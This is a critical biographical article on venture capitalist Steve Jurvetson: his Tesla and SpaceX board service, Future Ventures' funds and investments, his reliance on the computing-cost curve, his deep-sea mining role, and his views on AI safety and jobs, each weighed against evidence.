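Jurvetson returned to Tesla's board in April 2019, after about 17 months on leave. His profile in the *Preliminary Proxy Statement*, which includes Tesla's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2019), gives the dates of the leave but does not explain how the allegations were resolved. The statement lists him on the audit and disclosure controls committees. Tesla had set up the disclosure controls committee under its settlement with the SEC, partly to oversee Musk's public statements. Kabrina Chang, who studies business ethics at Boston University, had told Bloomberg a year earlier that a friend of Musk's was unlikely to give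 him objective advice, and on that view Jurvetson was an odd choice for that committee.

Jurvetson had only just returned to Tesla's board when, on 18 April, he and three other directors, Gracias, Brad Buss and Linda Johnson Rice, agreed with the board that they would not stand again when their terms ended, according to the company filing quoted by Electrek (2019). Tesla published the decision the next day. It planned to shrink the board from 11 members to seven so that the board could act "more nimbly and efficiently", and it wanted a larger share of newer directors, people with more time to give, and less overlap in expertise. *Tesla wants to cut size of board from 11 directors to 7* (Associated Press, 2019) reports that, according to the company, none of the four was leaving over a disagreement.

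Tesla did not say which reasons applied to which directors. At least two applied to Jurvetson, who had been on the board for almost ten years and had just started a new venture firm. The allegations may also have played a part, but three directors who had nothing to do with them were leaving on the same terms, so the decision is poor evidence of whether they did. Tesla also did not hold firmly to the smaller board, since it added Hiromichi Mizuno as a director in April 2020, before Jurvetson had left.

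Tesla stated that Jurvetson would leave the board at the 2020 annual meeting whether or not shareholders approved a plan to shorten directors' terms from three years to two. Only Gracias's departure date depended on that vote, but the Los Angeles Times (2019) incorrectly reported that Jurvetson's did too. Jurvetson served out his term, spending about as long on the board after his leave as he had spent away.

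### The return to SpaceX's board

SpaceX does not seem to have announced when Jurvetson's leave ended. It was private then, so it did not have to send shareholders the kind of statement that Tesla filed. In early 2019 it listed him in a fundraising notice to the SEC, but a director on leave is still a director, so the notice does not show that he had returned. Tesla's April 2019 profile of him is slightly better evidence, because it describes his leave from Tesla in detail and then calls him a SpaceX director without mentioning a leave there. He was probably active again at SpaceX by then. SpaceX's later account of his service runs from March 2009 without a break, and Reuters' *Factbox-IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* repeats that date without mentioning the leave.

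### DFJ becomes Threshold Ventures

DFJ's early-stage business dropped the founders' names 14 months after Jurvetson left. Axios' *DFJ to become Threshold Ventures* (2019) first reported the change on 16 January 2019. GeekWire reported that DFJ Growth, by then a separate affiliate, kept the old name, and that none of the three founders was still involved in the early-stage firm. Draper was running Draper Associates, Fisher was at DFJ Growth, and Jurvetson had started Future Ventures. Their absence was reason enough to rename the firm, even without the events of 2017.

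Emily Melton and Josh Stein, who had both worked at DFJ for many years, led the renamed firm as managing partners and set out to raise $250 million for its next fund, according to Pulse 2.0's *Threshold Ventures Is Targeting $250 Million For New Fund*. Threshold says its name refers to the moments when changes in markets and technology make very fast growth possible. It now invests mostly in software and software-based companies that serve healthcare and business customers, a much narrower field than the rockets, quantum computers and lab-grown meat that Jurvetson had brought to DFJ.

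## What is Future Ventures, and what has he done there?

Future Ventures is an early-stage venture firm in Los Altos, California, that Jurvetson runs with Maryanna Saenko. It backs fusion reactors, fertility treatments, AI chips and other technologies that may take well over ten years to pay off. Its main funds are small for Silicon Valley, at about $200 million each, but it has raised hundreds of millions more through separate funds for particular companies and themes.

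### How the firm began

In April 2018, less than five months after Jurvetson left DFJ, TechCrunch confirmed that he was starting a new firm. Future Ventures announced its launch and a first fund of $200 million on 15 February 2019. Some accounts therefore date the firm from 2018, while SpaceX's prospectus gives 2019, probably because that was the year of the public launch.

Saenko earned degrees in biomedical engineering and materials science at Carnegie Mellon University. She was a research engineer at Cabot, a chemicals company, and a consultant at Lux Research before moving into venture capital at Airbus Ventures. She then worked at DFJ and Khosla Ventures. In his launch post, Jurvetson (2019) called her "the most talented investor" he had worked with in his 24 years in venture capital.

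Press coverage of the firm tends to focus on Jurvetson, but several of its best-known investments are Saenko's. *Future Ventures Fund III* (Jurvetson, 2023) quotes a TechCrunch article that credits her with driving the investments in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the gene therapy manufacturer 64x Bio and the fertility company Gameto. The firm's website lists only one other investor, Nico Enriquez. He said in BR Venture Fund's *A Conversation with Nico Enriquez, Principal at Future Ventures* that the two founders had been looking to hire for some time before they met him at Stanford.

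### The funds

The firm raised a second fund in January 2021 and a third in April 2023, each of $200 million. Jurvetson (2021) wrote that investors had offered more for the second fund than the firm would accept. That fund has 100 limited partners and runs for 15 years, about five years longer than usual. Jurvetson announced a fourth fund on his blog in May 2025. In This Week in Startups' *Legendary VC Steve Jurvetson looks ahead at neutral networks, Tesla, nuclear power* (2025), the host said that each of the four funds was $200 million.

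Saenko told TechCrunch that the firm doesn't need larger funds because its first cheques are only $3 million to $6 million. A $200 million fund covers roughly 17 to 33 companies if half goes to first cheques and half is kept for later rounds. A larger fund would have to buy bigger stakes or back more startups than two partners can easily advise. It would also pay the partners more in yearly fees, whatever the results, so they give up income by capping the fund's size.

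They also manage money outside the cap. AUM13F's *Future Ventures Management LLC*, a compilation of regulatory filings, lists a $60 million fund for Commonwealth Fusion alone, two "Final Frontier" funds that raised $80.3 million and $53.3 million, and Future Ventures AI LLC, which raised $168.9 million. Together these four took in about $362 million, nearly as much as two of the main funds. Such vehicles let investors put more money into a promising company without tying up the main fund, but the investors give up the protection of a varied portfolio.

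The same listing gives the second fund's assets as $272 million and the AI vehicle's as $305.3 million, both well above the amounts raised. The figures are encouraging, but they are mostly estimates of what private shares are worth and don't measure how much cash the investors have received.

The firm's own publicity is a less useful guide to its results. Future Ventures credits its partners' early investments with "$1.7 trillion of aggregate value creation" and names SpaceX, Tesla and Skype among them. All three were DFJ investments, and the total appears to be the full value of companies in which the investors owned small stakes.

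### Why old industries?

Jurvetson described the firm's current strategy on the *Silicon Valley Girl* podcast on 8 July 2026, saying he looks for industries that have hardly ever seen a new entrant, some of them dominated by companies founded in the 1800s. About 40% of the portfolio is in life sciences and 60% in information technology, a term he seems to use broadly. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published a summary and translated transcript by 龙, titled *SpaceX和Tesla早期投资人：我正在押注能源、生命科学、替代蛋白质、新材料*.

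He took this approach from SpaceX and Tesla, which applied software and systems engineering to industries that had changed little in decades. He expects energy, farming and construction to change in the same way within about three years, with medicine soon after. He argued that the first three are huge, make up a growing share of the economy and use little digital technology. He was wrong about farming's share, which is only about 4% of world output and has been shrinking for decades. Farming could still be a good investment, however, and it uses a great deal of land and labour.

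The strategy also assumes that established companies will not get there first. The comments under *Every industry is becoming an IT business* (Jurvetson, 2019) include a quotation, apparently from one of his talks, stating as a universal rule that large companies "never innovate in a disruptive way in their core business". Its example is Apple's laptops, which it says had shown nothing innovative in over ten years. A year after the post, Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its laptops with its own, which were much faster for the power they used. Defenders of the rule could answer that a better laptop is an improvement, not a disruption, but then the rule depends on a narrow definition of disruption.

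Construction is a useful test because Jurvetson has had no success there yet. He said the firm had tried several times and was still looking. The right startup may not have come along, but buildings also differ from rockets in ways that matter to an investor. Sites and local rules vary, and a builder has fewer chances to repeat a design.

### The computing curve

Jurvetson bases much of his confidence on a chart that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Jurvetson has since added newer machines to it and calls it the most important chart ever made.

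The horizontal axis covers about 130 years, starting with the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census. The vertical axis shows how much computation an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy on the best-value machine of each period. Each mark on that axis is 100 times the one below, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points follow a roughly straight line, bending slightly upward, across five technologies: mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

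This is broader than Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about the number of components on a chip. Jurvetson objects to counting transistors because customers buy computation and memory. A different design can therefore keep the curve going when chipmakers struggle to fit more transistors on a chip. He thinks Intel fell behind the curve about 15 years ago and Nvidia took over, because its graphics chips do many simple calculations at once. In his view, custom AI chips are now extending the curve, and analog chips may come next.

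Jurvetson told This Week in Startups that computing power per dollar had doubled every year for 130 years and risen "a thousand billion billion-fold". These figures are inconsistent. A thousand billion billion is 10²¹, or about 70 doublings, which is one every 22 months over 130 years. Doubling every year would have produced a gain of about 10³⁹. Yearly doubling could be right for recent decades, since growth has sped up, but not for the whole period. The Chinese transcript gives a gain of only ten trillion, or 10¹³, which may be a translation error.

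Jurvetson infers that the curve will continue. In *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), he stressed that there was "absolutely no coupling to the economy". Two world wars and the Great Depression did not visibly disrupt it. But one of the machines he cites, a codebreaking computer, existed because a government at war paid for it. The smooth curve could mean that economic conditions have no effect, or that military spending made up for what private buyers could not afford.

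The main objection to extending the line is that something has to produce each new doubling, and chip features are now close enough to the size of atoms that making them smaller is very expensive. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Part of the recent gain also comes from a change in what counts as a calculation, because AI chips often use less precise numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply.

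Jurvetson has two replies. In July 2026 he said that the curve would not suddenly stop, and that a company announcing the end of progress is usually about to lose its market to a newcomer. The history of Intel and Nvidia supports him, and people have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. He also offers a possible mechanism, which is that new ideas combine old ones. A pool of *n* ideas contains 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each new idea doubles the number to try. However, most combinations are useless, and the growing number of researchers needed for each doubling on the curve suggests that the good ones are getting harder to find.

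The curve is better evidence for backing AI chips than fusion or cultured meat. Cheap computation can help an engineer design a reactor, but it doesn't make steel, concrete or permits cheap. Jurvetson accepts part of this. He told the podcast that anything involving physical objects takes time, and that even fully self-driving cars would spread slowly because people keep a car for 11 or 12 years.

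### Four companies

Future Ventures' most ambitious energy investment is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. The company aims to generate power by fusing hydrogen nuclei in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Its superconducting magnets produce stronger fields than older ones, so the chamber can be smaller. Future Ventures invested in its first large funding round, which closed in June 2019. By August 2025 Commonwealth had raised almost $3 billion and planned to start its test reactor, SPARC, in 2027, followed by a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. That schedule would fit within a 15-year fund but would be tight for a ten-year one. Jurvetson now also presents energy as an AI investment, calling it the third bottleneck for AI after talent and computing power.

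Gameto is trying to make egg freezing and in vitro fertilisation easier. Patients normally inject hormones for about two weeks so that their eggs mature in the body. Gameto's product, Fertilo, uses ovarian support cells grown from stem cells to finish maturing the eggs in a dish, which cuts the injections to a few days. Future Ventures led a $20 million round in January 2022. A woman in Peru gave birth to the first baby conceived with Fertilo in December 2024, and the following month US regulators cleared a late-stage trial to test whether the method produces enough healthy pregnancies.

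Mythic, which Jurvetson first backed at DFJ, makes analog chips for AI. A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A digital chip moves each weight out of memory and uses many transistors to multiply it. Mythic stores the weight as electric charge in a single transistor, so that the current through it represents the input times the weight. The currents from many transistors then add up on a shared wire. This saves energy, but electrical noise makes the answers less exact, and converting signals between analog and digital uses some of the energy saved.

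Mythic ran out of money in late 2022. It survived on a $13 million rescue round in 2023 and raised $125 million in December 2025. In the July 2026 interview, Jurvetson said that his firm had three investments in analog AI chips, including Mythic, and that the goal was to cut the energy per calculation 100-fold and then 100-fold again. Even the first 100-fold cut would greatly help data centres short of electricity. But customers would also need software that runs their existing models on the new chips, and many of Nvidia's challengers have failed to produce it.

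The firm's clearest AI success so far is probably MosaicML, which helped companies train their own language models cheaply. Naveen Rao, who had earlier founded Nervana, started it with three others, and Future Ventures was among its first investors in 2021. In *Future Ventures Fund III*, published in April 2023, Jurvetson described its product as AI models like GPT but ten times smaller. Two months later, the data company Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion, including payments to retain staff. Jurvetson was also an early investor in Zyphra, which trains AI models and publishes their weights. Zyphra was valued at $1 billion in 2025, but its investors still need a way to sell their shares.

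### The Metals Company

In April 2024, Jurvetson became vice chairman of The Metals Company and a special adviser to its chief executive. The company wants to collect potato-sized rocks called nodules from the Pacific floor, about four kilometres down. They contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, metals used in batteries and wiring. Unlike most of his investments, the company was already publicly traded. Jurvetson includes deep-sea mining among his bets on critical minerals, which he describes as the base of the AI hardware supply chain.

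Many marine scientists oppose the plan because nodules take millions of years to form and many animals live on them. Collecting machines would remove that habitat and stir up clouds of sediment. More than 40 years after a small mining test in 1979, researchers found the machine's tracks still visible, although some animals had returned. More than 30 governments have called for a ban, a moratorium or a pause.

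The company answers that the nodules lie loose on the seabed, so it can gather them without blasting or clearing forest, and that nickel mining on land is destroying rainforest in Indonesia. This is a serious argument if seabed metal replaces metal from the worst mines on land, but if demand grows enough to support both, seabed mining adds to the damage done on land.

The company has also tried to get around the slow international process by applying for a US permit in April 2025. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN's law of the sea treaty, had not yet finished its rules for commercial mining. The United States never joined the treaty and has its own seabed mining law from 1980. China and several other countries objected that no state acting alone may authorise mining in international waters.

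### What he says about AI

Jurvetson's longest-standing idea about AI is that engineers grow it instead of designing it. He titled a September 2014 blog post "Programming as parenting". He later told Ferriss (2018), in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, that deep learning was the biggest advance in engineering since the scientific method. He contributed an essay to the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on the economics of AI that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab released in December 2025.

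He gave his clearest statement on AI safety in *The difficulty with trying to understand how AI works* (2026), a five-minute Stanford Digital Economy Lab video about that essay. He said that no one understands the most capable systems and that "we will never have" safety, control or interpretability. He suggested replacing "AI" with "teenager" in any question about control. Parents can't prove that a teenager is safe or see how one thinks, and developers likewise can only improve how they raise the next model. In *AI and the Universal Innervation of the Economy* (2026), Jurvetson summed up the interview as "more akin to parenting a teenager than intelligent design".

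He is right that nobody can prove a large model safe in the way an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but "never" is a much stronger claim. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found patterns inside a language model that corresponded to particular concepts, and changed its behaviour by strengthening them. This falls far short of a full explanation, but nobody can do as much with a teenager. Control can also be partial. A developer that can't prove a model harmless can still test it, limit its access to other systems, or decide not to release it.

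Jurvetson also said that training a model on human feedback to keep it within limits amounts to "mind control", and that enough of it destroys the ability to reason. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's average exam score was almost the same before such training (73.7%) and after it (74.0%), but that the training made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. Heavy-handed training may well do more damage, but these results give no reason to think that developers must sacrifice intelligence to keep a model within limits.

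He is much less certain about when AI might surpass people. In July 2026 he cited a forecast, which he attributed to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, of a 30% chance of superintelligence the following year. He said he was pleased that someone had committed to a number, but did not offer his own. He admitted that he put the possibility in a vague future partly because it was easier than thinking the problem through. He also noted that humans still set the goals when AI helps improve AI, and thought this small remaining part might be the most important.

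His main regulatory concern is jobs. In the Stanford video he complained of a "complete lack of any regulatory or policy perspective" on the move to an economy that needs little human labour, but he proposed no policy. In July he said no politician was seriously planning for unemployment of 30% to 50%. He sounded less worried in an earlier interview for MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact*, where he expected automation to create more jobs than it destroyed in the near to medium term and gave Uber's drivers as an example of the new work.

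Driving is now his main example of work that will disappear. He said in the Stanford video that just under 19% of people with full-time jobs drive for a living, and that within 20 years no human would have a reason to drive. He seems to mean workers worldwide, since the American share is closer to 3%. If people keep their cars for 12 years, as he says, nearly every new car would have to be fully autonomous by about 2034 for human driving to end on his schedule.
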